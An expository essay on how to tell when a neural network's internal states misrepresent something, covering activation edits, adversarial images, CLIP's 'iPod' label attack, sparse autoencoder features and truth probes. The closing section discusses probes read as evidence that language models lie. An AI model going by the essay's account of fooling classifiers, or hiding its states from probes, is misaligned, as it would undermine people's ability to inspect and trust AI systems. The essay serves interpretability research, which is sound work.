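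Sun and colleagues tried neither, because they wanted a practical way to catch errors. In a set of word problems, their detector flagged 178 steps that were wrong and 22 that were right. They told the model that each flagged step looked suspicious and asked it to try again. With the most successful messages, the model corrected 21 of the wrong steps (11.8 per cent) and left all the right ones unchanged. A new message changes the input to the whole network, so these corrections don't show which state had been wrong.

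An experiment on counting comes closer to testing this. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images. The researchers found a direction for each count, then pushed the activations away from the model's mistaken count and towards the true one. Moderate pushes improved counting by InternVL2-1B, a small model, on four sets of artificial images. Random pushes made its counting worse, as did very large pushes in the right direction.

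This is good evidence that the states affect the count. But the edit subtracted the wrong number and added the right one at the same time, so the improvement could come from correcting a false state, strengthening a true one, or both.

### A minus sign in the wrong place

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, edited activations on a larger set of natural mistakes. Language models sometimes work through a long calculation correctly except for a single sign. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus instead of a plus and got 323 instead of 83. The researchers studied such errors in five models, on matrix determinants and integration by parts. In most cases, the push towards the wrong sign appeared only in the last quarter of the layers. The researchers identified a direction in the activations that pushed towards a minus, and subtracted it.

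In Llama-3.3-70B, this edit flipped 13 of 14 wrongly written minus signs in integration problems held back for testing. Across all the models, a random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 signs. But the edit also broke correct answers in Llama: all 24 of the correctly written minus signs in integration and 131 of 138 in determinants. The 72 correct plus signs in determinants stayed correct. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the direction represents *this answer is minus* and does not distinguish a right minus from a wrong one.

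The answers that the intervention broke are not evidence against misrepresentation. If a state means *the sign here is minus*, it is false in the errors and true in the correct answers. Pushing it towards plus should therefore fix the errors and break the correct answers, and it did. Harding's test would push each state only towards its true value, so it would leave correct minus signs unchanged.

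A more serious difficulty is that these layers are close to the output, so the state might mean only *write a minus next*. That is an instruction and can't be false about mathematics, but subtracting it would have the same effect on the output as subtracting a false representation of the problem. The test is easiest to interpret near the output, because little happens after the edit, but a state about the problem is also hardest to distinguish there from a decision about the next word.

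An edit can improve a model's output even when no state was false, as happened with Qwen. Two of Qwen's late layers always push towards a minus sign, even when the model correctly writes a plus. A constant push carries no information about which sign is right, so these layers fail Harding's first criterion. They have a bias, and Qwen makes errors when nothing counteracts it strongly enough. The edit still corrected 11 of 39 wrong minus signs in Qwen's determinants, so a researcher who looked only at the improvement would wrongly report 11 misrepresentations.

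### When the edit fails

A failed edit is also hard to interpret, because a network may have several routes to the same output. If several states carry the same error, correcting one may not change the output. In Phi-4, the wrong sign appeared at the same late stage as in the other models, but the edit flipped only 6 of 173 wrong minus signs in determinants and 4 of 108 in integration. About 15 layers contributed to the sign, and the model's preference for it was unusually strong. In Llama, removing the sign direction from most single layers had almost no effect, but removing it from five layers together greatly reduced the preference.

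The same caution applies to a negative result in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026). Probes could read from a model's activations whether a sum involved a carried digit. But pushing one activation in one layer along the probe's direction moved the model no further towards the matching answer than control edits did. The model may not have used the information in that form, or it may have had other copies. In Othello-GPT, editing several layers worked better than editing one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) suggests this is because several layers gradually build a representation of the board while others are already using it.

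An edit may also take effect later than the researcher expects. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) describes a component of the activations that reliably encodes the answer to a sum. Replacing it with the same component from another sum produced the other sum's full answer in only 3.2 to 6.4 per cent of cases. The proposed explanation is that this component steers the next digit, while a different one controls the digit the model is currently writing. A researcher who scored only the digit being written could wrongly conclude that the model didn't use the component. To catch effects that later processing hides, Harding suggests checking how an edit changes the prediction readable from each later layer, as well as the final output.

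Another weakness is that Harding's conditions refer to every suitable probe, but a researcher can train only a few and treat them as a sample. If the later layers decode the property in a way that none of these probes captures, an edit can produce the intended result on every trained probe without changing what the later layers decode. For example, one method removes a property by repeatedly deleting the directions that linear probes rely on, but Harding notes that non-linear probes could still detect the property afterwards.

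Nobody can check every other property that an edit might change. Harding recommends testing those that appear in any plausible rival explanation, keeping the edit small, and comparing its side effects with those of random edits. For BERT, a researcher would certainly check the part of speech of "danced", but she might not think to check for some regularity in the training sentences that has no name in grammar, which could be what the edit changed.

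Researchers can correct a state without a probe by copying in an activation from another input. To correct "waltzes", they might take the activation from a sentence that also uses the word as a noun and that BERT judges correctly. But as Harding points out, this assumes that the borrowed activation represents the noun correctly, which is the kind of claim the test was meant to check. BERT might have judged that sentence correctly despite misrepresenting the word. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the activation before a wrong sign with an average from correct runs, the replacement repaired almost nothing. In the layers that always push towards a minus, the activations from correct and incorrect runs were the same, so there was no correct version to copy.

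### The property and the task

Even if an edit passes every check, the result depends on the property and task the researcher chose. In the simplified animal network, silencing the horse unit for a cow at night makes the output "horse" less likely. If the property is the animal's species, the edit corrected a false state and improved the output, so the unit misrepresented the cow. If the property is *horse's outline*, the unit's state was already accurate, and there was nothing to correct. The test can't determine which property the unit represents, because the researcher must assume a property before testing whether the state is wrong about it. Harding accepts that when two properties are so closely linked that no edit can change one without the other, it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

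She also stipulates the task, whereas Shea's theory would derive it from how the system came to perform as it does. Silencing the unit improves the farmer's count but removes a warning that the neighbour needs. By this test, the unit's response to the cow is a misrepresentation on the farm but not on the road.

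## Whether the network's state or the researcher's label is wrong

The correction test assumes the researcher chose the right property, so it can't distinguish a mistaken state from a wrong label. An engineer who confuses the two will retrain a unit that was working or leave a faulty one alone.

### What each theory would examine

The theories of content look for the answer in different places.

| What fixes content | What to examine | The state is wrong if | The label is wrong if |
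|---|---|---|---|
| Training history | Which firings lowered the loss | The exceptions raised the loss or were a by-product | Training rewarded the exceptions too |
| Purposes of designers and users | How the state helps with the task | The exceptions make the system worse at its task | The state helps by tracking something else |
| The system's own error detection | How further learning would change the state | Learning would remove the exceptions | Learning would keep them |
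| Causal dependence | Which response would survive without the other | The exceptions depend on the labelled cases, and not the reverse | The exceptions would survive alone |
| Structure | Where the pattern for an exception lies among the others | The pattern is in the wrong place for its target | The patterns match some other set of relations better |

Perlman would always change the label, and Egan would decide based on the purpose of the explanation. For everyone else, whether the state or the label is wrong is at least partly an empirical question, though one test is rarely enough to answer it.

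### Tests that separate rival labels

The simplest precaution is to choose a label using half of the photographs and write it down before counting its errors on the other half. A label that just lists the photographs that made the unit fire will match none of the new firings. But "horse or cow at night" will do about as well on the second half as on the first, because the horse unit responds to cows in the dark fairly regularly. The test therefore catches labels that fit by accident, but it can't determine whether the unit represents horses and regularly responds to cows in the dark by mistake, or represents "horse or cow at night".

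A researcher can also look for inputs that fit one rival label but not the other. A cardboard cut-out of a horse separates *horse's outline* from *horse*, and so does a horse lying down in long grass. Geiger and colleagues discuss a task in which a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and has to say whether the pairs are alike, that is, both matched or both mismatched. Suppose the child succeeds, and we think one of her inner states means that the two items in the second pair are the same. She should then also succeed when we replace the faces with arrows pointing up or down. If she fails, the state represents sameness only within some narrower range, if at all. Tests like this show what a state responds to, but not whether that is also what it means, which is what Millikan and Neander disagree about in the case of the frog.

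A commenter on Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue proposes checking what the system expects to observe next. If someone sees a cow at night, confidently expects to see a horse when the light comes on, and then sees a cow, they were wrong. If they expected brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, perhaps their state meant "horse or cow at night". The same test applies to the camera network, where about 83 per cent of the animals that made the horse unit fire had manes. If the unit fires at a cow and the network then predicts a mane with a probability of 0.98, it is treating the cow as a horse. A prediction of 0.83 would fit the mixed category instead.

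Checking the network's further expectations is the most informative of the tests when it is possible, but an image classifier that only outputs a word has no further expectations to check. Another commenter points out that later layers may correct a detector's errors, so a sensible expectation doesn't prove that the detector was right.

We can also ask what training rewarded, but as with the horse unit, the answer may not tell us which label is right. A third commenter proposes looking at future selection instead. Suppose you tell a friend that you saw a horse last night, the friend says it was a cow because it had horns, and from then on your horse state no longer responds to cows at night. The proposal implies that the state was malfunctioning when you saw the cow. This handles cases that past training doesn't settle, but it makes whether last night's response was a mistake depend on a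 conversation that might never take place.

### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered to make a network misclassify it, usually by using the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the pixels. The change can be too small for a person to notice. When a network classifies an altered picture of a dog as a cat, it seems obvious that something in the network is wrong.

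Ilyas and colleagues argued otherwise in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered each training picture so that a network would assign it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set was full of mislabelled pictures, such as dogs labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, it got 63.3 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for a network trained on the original pictures and labels.

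The visible animals in the new training set were unrelated to the labels, so the fresh network must have learned from the alterations how to recognize real cats. The alterations therefore contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats. These patterns predict the class well, but a tiny change to the pixels can add or remove them. If a network's cat state means *such a pattern is present*, that state was correct for the altered dog.

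The experiment shows, surprisingly, that the pattern is real, but it doesn't show that the cat state means the pattern. Training rewarded responses to both the pattern and cats because they occurred together. A follower of Millikan could say that responding to the pattern was useful only because a cat was usually present.

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), Buckner asks whether the patterns in these findings are something science could reliably study or merely artefacts of how deep networks process images. An artefact can still be useful for prediction. For example, red dots in a flash photograph are good evidence of eyes, although the eyes aren't red. So the fact that a pattern helps a network classify cats doesn't by itself show that the network has discovered something about cats.

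Some adversarial images contain no fragile cat pattern for the network's state to have detected correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran described how to construct such images, which fool a network but are useless for training another one in the way Ilyas and colleagues had done.

More recent work suggests that this can happen because networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions for different features then can't all be perpendicular, so each feature slightly affects the readings of others. Suppose a cat state fires when its reading reaches 0.8, and its direction overlaps by 0.1 with those of 50 unrelated features. An ordinary picture of a dog might activate three of them at strength 1, which adds 0.3 to the reading. But an attacker can raise all 50 by 0.2 each, which adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2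 = 1 and makes the state fire even though nothing in the picture is specific to cats.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that in small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changes how easily an attacker can fool the model, and changing how easily the model is fooled also changes the amount of superposition. Its evidence from real models is weaker, because nobody can directly control how much superposition they contain. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable to these attacks, and presents it as an addition to earlier explanations. It also suggests why one altered image often fools several networks. Correlations in the training data influence how features share dimensions, so networks trained on similar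 data can have similar interference. This weakens the argument that the patterns should be treated as real features of cats on the grounds that independent networks respond to the same ones.

Whether the state or the label is wrong depends on which of the two explanations applies. If the altered image contains a pattern that actually predicts cats, *cat pattern* is a serious alternative to the label *cat*. If interference makes the state fire, the only label that removes the error is something like *cat, or any mixture of features strong enough to make the state fire*, which merely restates when the state fires.

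### An apple labelled "iPod"

The best-known mistake of this kind was produced without mathematics in CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that learned by matching images with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues showed CLIP a photograph of a green apple and had it choose from a list of labels. It gave "Granny Smith" a probability of 85.6 per cent. When they attached a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it to the apple, CLIP gave "iPod" 99.7 per cent. They also found single units that responded to photographs of something, drawings of it and its written name.

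Suppose such a unit fires at iPods and at the word "iPod". It might mean *iPod*, in which case it was wrong about the apple, or *iPod or the word "iPod"*, in which case it was right. CLIP's training gives the second label some independent support, so it may be more than a way to excuse the error. People often repeat the words in a picture when they caption it, so responding to written words would have helped CLIP match images with captions. The unit might even mean *the caption probably mentions an iPod*, which could be true of this photograph, since someone might well caption it "apple with an iPod label".

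The final answer is still wrong on that reading, because the same caption would also mention an apple, and CLIP gave "Granny Smith" at most 0.3 per cent. That score is low partly because the procedure makes the scores for all the labels add up to 100 per cent. So the unit may have correctly indicated that "iPod" was relevant, and the mistake may have arisen when a later step weighed the written word against the fruit.

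CLIP alone doesn't predict anything further about the object, so we can't run the most useful test on it. We could run the test on a system that uses CLIP's activations to answer questions. If the system answers that the object plays music, it has mistaken the apple for an iPod. If it answers that you can eat the object after removing the paper, it was only reading the word written there.

### Valid arguments and believable conclusions

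Logic provides cleaner cases because researchers can separate an argument's validity from the truth of its conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid (as long as there are some canines), but its conclusion is false. People tend to judge arguments with believable conclusions as valid, and *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reported a similar tendency in language models.

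Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked inside ten models for the source of this conflation. They built 1,280 two-premise arguments, half with true conclusions and half with false ones, and asked the models which were valid. The table shows the percentage that Qwen2.5-32B judged correctly when it answered immediately and when it wrote out its reasoning first.

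| Argument | Immediate answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9 | 93.1 |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5 | 86.6 |

When the model answered immediately, a helpful conclusion raised its accuracy by 39.1 percentage points on valid arguments and 30.5 on invalid ones. The average, 0.35 as a fraction, is the size of the bias. It would be 0 for a model that ignored whether the conclusion was true and 1 for a model that considered nothing else. When the model reasoned in writing first, the bias fell to about 0.1.

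To find the states involved, Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the activations for arguments the model called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid, which gave a validity direction. They found a truth direction the same way, using single statements the model called true or false. In late layers, adding or subtracting either direction reversed nearly all of the corresponding judgements. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the similarity between the two directions was between roughly 0.5 and 0.64, while the validity direction's similarity to directions for two unrelated judgements was between −0.17 and 0.13. In some late layers, the truth direction could reverse judgements of validity, and the validity direction could reverse judgements of truth. Across 57 combinations of models and prompts, bias tended to be greater when the two directions were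 more similar.

We could say that the state means *valid* and is often false because believable conclusions influence it. Or we could say that it means something like *acceptable*, which covers both logical and factual merit, and that it was right about many of the arguments the model misjudged. We can rule out extreme labels such as *true conclusion*. If the state had meant that and controlled the answer, the model would have got every argument wrong where validity and truth disagree, but it got most of them right.

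The directions alone can't show whether *valid* or *acceptable* is the right label, because the researchers sorted the arguments by the model's own answers. They did this deliberately, to capture what the model treated as valid. But an invalid argument that the model classified as valid then counts as an example of "valid", so any bias in the model's answers becomes part of the state's definition. If the four groups of arguments were equally large, the rates in the table would mean that 68 per cent of the arguments the model classified as valid had true conclusions, compared with 33 per cent of those it classified as invalid. Some of the similarity between the two directions could come from this difference. Sorting the arguments by their actual validity would give a direction to compare with the one based on the model's answers.

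Written reasoning provides better evidence. When models reasoned first, the bias was much smaller, but the similarity between the directions was not significantly different, so the overlap doesn't make errors inevitable. A model that recognises 93 per cent of the valid arguments with false conclusions after working through them doesn't seem to use "valid" to mean *acceptable*, which is a good reason to count its immediate answers as mistakes.

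Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by adding, in one layer, 1.5 times the difference between the average activation in the validity task and in the truth task. In Qwen2.5-32B, the bias fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent. The edit apparently spread the mistakes more evenly between believable and unbelievable conclusions without making them much rarer. We would expect this if the edit removed an influence on the judgement but didn't supply the correct answer. It isn't evidence that the bias was hiding an accurate validity state.

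Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises. If so, training on that text did little to make the models distinguish *valid* from *valid with a true conclusion*. A historical theory may then leave the content unsettled, as it did for the horse unit when the training set contained no cows at night.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

When a feature comes from a sparse autoencoder, as the known-name feature did, there is a third suspect besides the network and the label. Researchers train the autoencoder to copy the activations of the network they are studying. It converts an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, then rebuilds the activation by multiplying each strength by a fixed direction of length 1 and adding up the results. A common form of its loss is

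loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Here x̂ is the reconstructed activation, and λ sets the penalty for using features. After training, a researcher or a language model reads passages on which a feature fires strongly and labels the feature.

The penalty λ on feature strength can make a feature disagree with its label even if the original network has made no mistake. Suppose a language model adds a direction *s* to its activation for every word that begins with S, and a perpendicular direction *w* for the word "short", both of length 1. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction incurs a penalty of 2λ at "short". But if the second feature's direction points halfway between *s* and *w*, that feature can reconstruct the whole activation alone at a strength of √2, and the penalty is only about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the one with the smaller penalty.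 The feature labelled "begins with S" is then inactive at "short", although the model still represents the word's first letter. Chanin and colleagues found features that behave this way in *A Is for Absorption* (2024) and call the effect feature absorption.

False alarms can also come from the autoencoder. A commenter on Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue gives the example of a cat feature that also fires on raccoons. The network's own cat detector might not respond to raccoons. To find out, a researcher has to examine the network itself, for instance by training a probe for cats on the original activations and checking whether later layers treat the raccoon as a cat.

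The label may be at fault too, especially if the person who wrote it saw only the strongest firings. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang and colleagues tested labels that GPT-4 had written for single units in the older model GPT-2 XL. Even the labels with the highest confidence scores were often wrong about when a unit would fire. Although the study tested only units, researchers often label autoencoder features in much the same way.

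A test on equal numbers of positive and negative examples can hide how often a feature fires outside its label. Suppose 1,000 words in a million are about horses, and a feature fires at 900 of these and at 0.1 per cent of the others. On a balanced sample, "horse" would look like an almost perfect label. But across the full million words, the feature would fire at 999 words that have nothing to do with horses, which is more than half of its firings. A researcher has to sample ordinary firings, including weak ones, to find these cases, which may be errors, noise or signs that the feature represents something else.

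Changing the size of the autoencoder may change its features. A larger one may replace a single broad feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Williams and colleagues question the assumption that one of these descriptions must be the true one, and recommend judging each by how well it supports prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. This seems reasonable, but it affects how we count errors. For the same network, a small autoencoder might have a "horse" feature that fires wrongly at cows in the dark, while a larger one has a "large animal at night" feature that fires correctly at the same cows. We could attribute the error to the network only if something in its own processing, such as a later layer's response, treated those cows as horses.

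### When every account fits

A proof shows that, without restrictions, there is no limit to how researchers can redescribe activations. The proof concerns causal abstraction, in which a simple causal model stands in for a network. To test whether the two match, researchers copy part of the network's internal state from a run on one input into a run on another, and check whether the output changes as the simple model predicts. They can copy a unit directly, or they can first use a mapping to convert the activations into new variables, swap one of those, and convert the result back.

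*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs that task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always produce different activations, that some activation in each layer leads to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables. Roughly, the result holds because the activations then identify the input exactly. A complicated enough mapping can look up the input, compute what the algorithm would do after the swap, and choose activations that produce that output, so the mapping performs the computation that we attribute to the network.

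Their experiments went further than the theorem, because the match appeared even in networks that couldn't do the task. The task was to complete a sentence with the right name. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model has to continue with "Juana". With a flexible mapping, a simple algorithm for the task correctly predicted the behaviour of language models with random weights in 100 per cent of the swaps. One model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps of training, but the most flexible mapping fitted it almost perfectly from the start.

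Passing a swap test therefore isn't enough to settle a disputed label. If we allow every mapping, then *horse*, *horse's outline* and *horse or cow at night* could each be the inner variable of some algorithm that gives the same outputs, and the swaps would support all three.

One remedy is to allow only linear mappings, which form each new variable as a weighted sum of activations. Linear mappings fitted the 410-million-parameter model well only once it had learned the task. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear mappings can also mislead. They imagine a language model with one extra unit that registers whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no connections to later layers. Another direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

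Suppose the extra unit is 3 for a man and −3 for a woman, and the value along the verb direction is 1 for both, where positive means singular. The state is then (3, 1) for "the man" and (−3, 1) for "the woman". A researcher swaps only the part of the state that lies along the diagonal between the two directions. Copying this part from "the woman" into "the man" subtracts 3 from both numbers and gives (0, −2), so the model predicts a plural verb. The swap makes it look as though the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are", although nothing in the model uses the extra unit.

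The researchers found the same thing in real models. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear mapping produced what looked like a variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition, and swapping its value changed the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But when the researchers removed the two directions the mapping used, accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random directions left it at about 99.1. This is strong evidence that the model's addition didn't depend on those two directions, though models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The same method could also make the carry change answers by amounts other than ten, which no sensible algorithm for addition would do.

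Sutter, Yao and colleagues also suggest looking at how the states are arranged. In their study of real subject-verb agreement, the states for singular subjects already lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and the states for plural subjects lay in the region that produced plural verbs. In the spurious cases, the inputs differed along one direction, while the outputs changed along a perpendicular one.

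Researchers can also require a mapping to work on inputs it wasn't fitted to. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their flexible mapping on sentences with new names, it failed. Geiger and colleagues consider this requirement the most important. They accept that even a strange mapping gives real control over a network, so they are willing to say the network implements the algorithm, but they deny that every such claim explains much. If the states researchers pick out don't reflect how the network works, they will be little use for predicting what it does with new inputs or after more training.

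### When to change the label

Geiger and colleagues also consider labels that almost fit. Suppose a network nearly always behaves as if it compared two objects and registered "same" or "different", but on one mismatched pair it enters its usual state for "same" and gives the wrong answer. We can say that it misrepresented that pair, or we can describe it with a second algorithm that makes an exception for the pair. The network follows the second algorithm perfectly, so under that description it misrepresented nothing. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the first description may still be the better explanation, because it is simpler and likely to predict more, or because the larger system treats the wrong answer as something to correct.

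We can therefore judge a new label by whether it correctly predicts new cases. *Horse's outline* predicts that the unit will fire at a cardboard cut-out of a horse, which nobody considered when they chose the label *horse*. If the unit does fire, the researcher has learned something about it and should change the label. An exception for last night's cow predicts nothing about any other animal, so adding it only keeps us from counting the cow as an error.

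The label *horse or cow at night* is harder to judge, because it correctly predicts that the unit will fire at many new cows in the dark. Sutter, Yao and colleagues distinguish a feature's input side, which is what sets it off, from its output side, which is what it does. The broader label describes the horse unit's input side well. If the network also expects a mane about 83 per cent of the time after the unit fires, the label fits the output side too, and the researcher should adopt it, even if the farmer's count is still wrong. But if the network confidently expects a mane every time, the broader label fits only the input side. The unit's output still makes sense only for horses, and changing the label would hide the mistake that explains the failed prediction.

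The comparison requires outputs that a researcher can examine separately. An ordinary image classifier does little with its cat state except produce the label "cat", which people chose. This is partly why it is hard to say whether an adversarial image causes a misrepresentation inside the classifier or only produces a label that its users didn't want.

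## Whether a language model's states answer to facts or only to text

An image classifier is clearly meant to sort pictures, even though people chose its labels, such as "cat". It is less clear what a language model's state has to match to be right. Suppose a model is continuing a flat-earth pamphlet that reads "Whatever they taught you in school, the Earth is", and the next word is "flat". If the model gives "flat" a probability of 0.9, its loss on that word is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If it gives "round" 0.9 and "flat" 0.1, its loss is 2.30. Training on this text therefore rewards the model for predicting the false word.

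Suppose a language model is continuing a pamphlet whose author says the Earth is flat, and a state in a middle layer leads it to write "flat". The state is false if its content is *the Earth is flat*, but true if its content is *this author says the Earth is flat*. The activation, its causes and its effect on the next word are the same on both readings, which differ only in whether the state's truth depends on the shape of the Earth or on what the pamphlet says.

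The model may also have some states that answer to facts and others that answer only to text. If the pamphlet then quotes an astronomer's reply, a model that had registered only the pamphleteer's opinion would predict the reply badly. So we can't tell which standard applies to a particular state just from knowing that the model was trained on text.

### When a text-trained network could be about the world

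The worry is older than language models. In 1990, Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which each definition only leads to more Chinese words. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask the same about the lists of numbers inside a language model. Researchers use the word "grounding" for several things, such as linking a word to sensory images or to entries in a database. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these only link one representation to another, and that the problem concerns how a representation connects to the thing it is about. They propose two conditions for this:

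- the state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes;
- evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carried this information.

Language models can easily meet the first condition. People who write about horses have usually seen some or read the work of people who have, so their text carries information about horses. We know about quarks and ancient cities through similar chains of information.

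The second condition is meant to allow for error, as functions do in Dretske's theory. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't require the state to be reliable, so a model that often outputs made-up facts can still have states about the world, as long as training selected those states for tracking it.

Their clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which follows pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. People rank several of the model's answers to the same question. Engineers train a second network to predict these rankings, then adjust the language model so that the second network scores its answers highly. The raters' instructions usually include a preference for truthful answers. The model still works by predicting the next piece of text, which Coelho Mollo and Millière call its proximate function. But it now also has the ultimate function of stating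 facts correctly, and a state that training preserved because it helped with this is false when it doesn't fit the facts.

This argument explains how the same word could involve an error in a chatbot but not in the model it came from. Its weak point is that the raters may be wrong, as in Williams's example of the Polish capital. Someone could always say that the state's content is *raters will accept this* rather than a claim about the facts, and for most questions the two agree. But if the raters looked up the answers, their rankings depended on the facts, which is some reason to think that training selected the state for tracking the facts.

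Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training can be enough, in some domains, for a model's states to answer to facts. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model with limited capacity does better to track the situation than to memorise the descriptions. Their example is Othello-GPT, whose internal representations of the board helped it predict legal moves.

The argument works well for Othello because the rules determine which moves appear in the records. But writers' beliefs are the immediate cause of most text. A state that tracks what writers believe about the Earth's shape would help a model predict both pamphlets and textbooks, while one that tracks the actual shape would help only where writers are right about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect pre-training to produce states about the world only in limited domains.

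They also don't think pictures solve the problem. In the 2023 version of their paper, they argue that CLIP has no obvious function involving the world, because it was trained only to match images with captions. If so, CLIP's "iPod" unit could be wrong about which caption went with the photograph of the apple, but not about the apple itself.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects that the theory could treat two identical models differently. He imagines a pre-trained model so good that the later training leaves its weights unchanged. The theory implies that this model refers to the world while an identical model that skipped the later training does not. He finds this absurd, given how often engineers copy models. The case raises the same problem as the lucky network, and a defender of historical theories will accept the result for the same reasons. A defender could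 also point out that selection can preserve a trait as well as change it. If the later training would have removed the state had it produced false answers, that training helps explain why the state is still there.

Another objection is that people supply all the standards. When Coelho Mollo and Millière summarised their argument in a Brains Blog post, a reader replied that engineers also tune industrial controllers until they guide a machine successfully, so the same reasoning would give the controllers' states meaning. In their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière answer the general objection by arguing that a state can owe its content to people without needing anyone to interpret it. Most of us can refer to enriched uranium only because experts can identify it, but our thoughts are still about uranium. This seems right, though it doesn't explain why a language model's states should have meaning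 if a controller's don't. One could accept that a controller represents the quantity it regulates.

### The view that contents concern only words

Mallory concluded that word embeddings represent only the contexts in which words appear, and some philosophers and scientists hold a similar view of language models. Søgaard describes the view that a model captures how expressions relate to each other but not what they refer to. Such a model could infer "she bought a vehicle" from "she bought a car" without any state that represents cars.

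Bender and Koller illustrate the view with a story about an octopus. Two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the signals, and eventually cuts the cable and answers both castaways. It has never encountered a coconut, and the signal for "coconut" seems to mean nothing to it beyond its place among other signals.

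This view still allows misrepresentation, but only of text. If the octopus expects "raft" and the castaway sends "roof", it is wrong about the message, but it cannot be wrong about coconuts, however bad its advice on opening them. Likewise, the model that wrote "flat" would have been wrong only if the pamphlet had continued with another word.

The view that a model's states answer only to text has the advantage of assuming nothing beyond what pre-training obviously rewarded. Søgaard replies that it can't explain how engineers align the word spaces of two languages without a dictionary, which they can do because words for similar things are arranged similarly in both. He argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only relations among expressions. However, the arrangements could match because speakers of both languages write about the same world, even if each model's states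 are only about its own language. Søgaard claims evidence only for what he calls weak reference, which is reference to some representation of the world, not to the world itself.

Training on ratings is harder to reconcile with the view that a model's states answer only to text. Suppose pre-training left a model inclined to name Sydney as Australia's capital, and raters consistently marked this wrong. If a state now leads the model to say "Canberra", it has persisted even though the word statistics favored "Sydney". Defenders of the view could say that the state predicts what raters approve, and that a rating is just another response to text. To tell whether the state is about raters' approval or about Canberra, we need cases in which approval and fact differ.

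### How truth probes work

A truth probe is a linear probe that researchers train on true and false statements, such as "The city of Surat is located in India". For the activations z in some layer, they fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that the score

s = w · z + b

is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The weights pick out a truth direction, and the score shows how far along it a new statement lies.

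Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), object that such a probe may have found something that only correlates with truth. Suppose a set of 1,000 statements contains 480 that are true and often repeated, 480 that are false and rarely repeated, 20 that are true but rarely repeated, and 20 that are popular misconceptions. A direction that tracked how often people repeat a statement would classify 96 per cent of the set correctly but misclassify all 40 statements in the last two groups.

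*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* proposes four conditions for calling an inner state belief-like. The state should be accurate on subjects where we would expect the model to be well informed. It should be coherent, so that a statement and its negation don't both count as true. It should be uniform, so that one direction works across different subjects. And the model should use the state in producing its output. Harding tests this last condition with interventions.

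Requiring accuracy makes misrepresentation harder to find. If a state means *true*, it will be wrong wherever the model learned a falsehood from its training text. Suppose this happened for 5 per cent of the statements. The direction that carries the model's own classification of statements as true or false then agrees with the labels 95 per cent of the time. If mixing in an unrelated direction raises the agreement to 97 per cent, the fitting procedure will choose the mixture. This is Fodor's principle of charity again, because the procedure favours whichever direction makes the model wrong least often.

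### When the probe and the answer disagree

Truth probes attracted attention partly because they were often right when a model's answer was wrong, which some researchers took as a sign that models lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined these disagreements in *Cognitive Dissonance*, using GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two models that are now very old. They tested the models on yes–no questions (BoolQ), science exam questions with one right and one wrong option (SciQ), and true or false claims (CREAK). For each dataset, they compared the answer the model gave the higher probability with that of a linear probe on its last layer. The table gives the percentage correct for GPT-J, with a weighted average of the two methods in the last column.

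| Dataset | Model's answer | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

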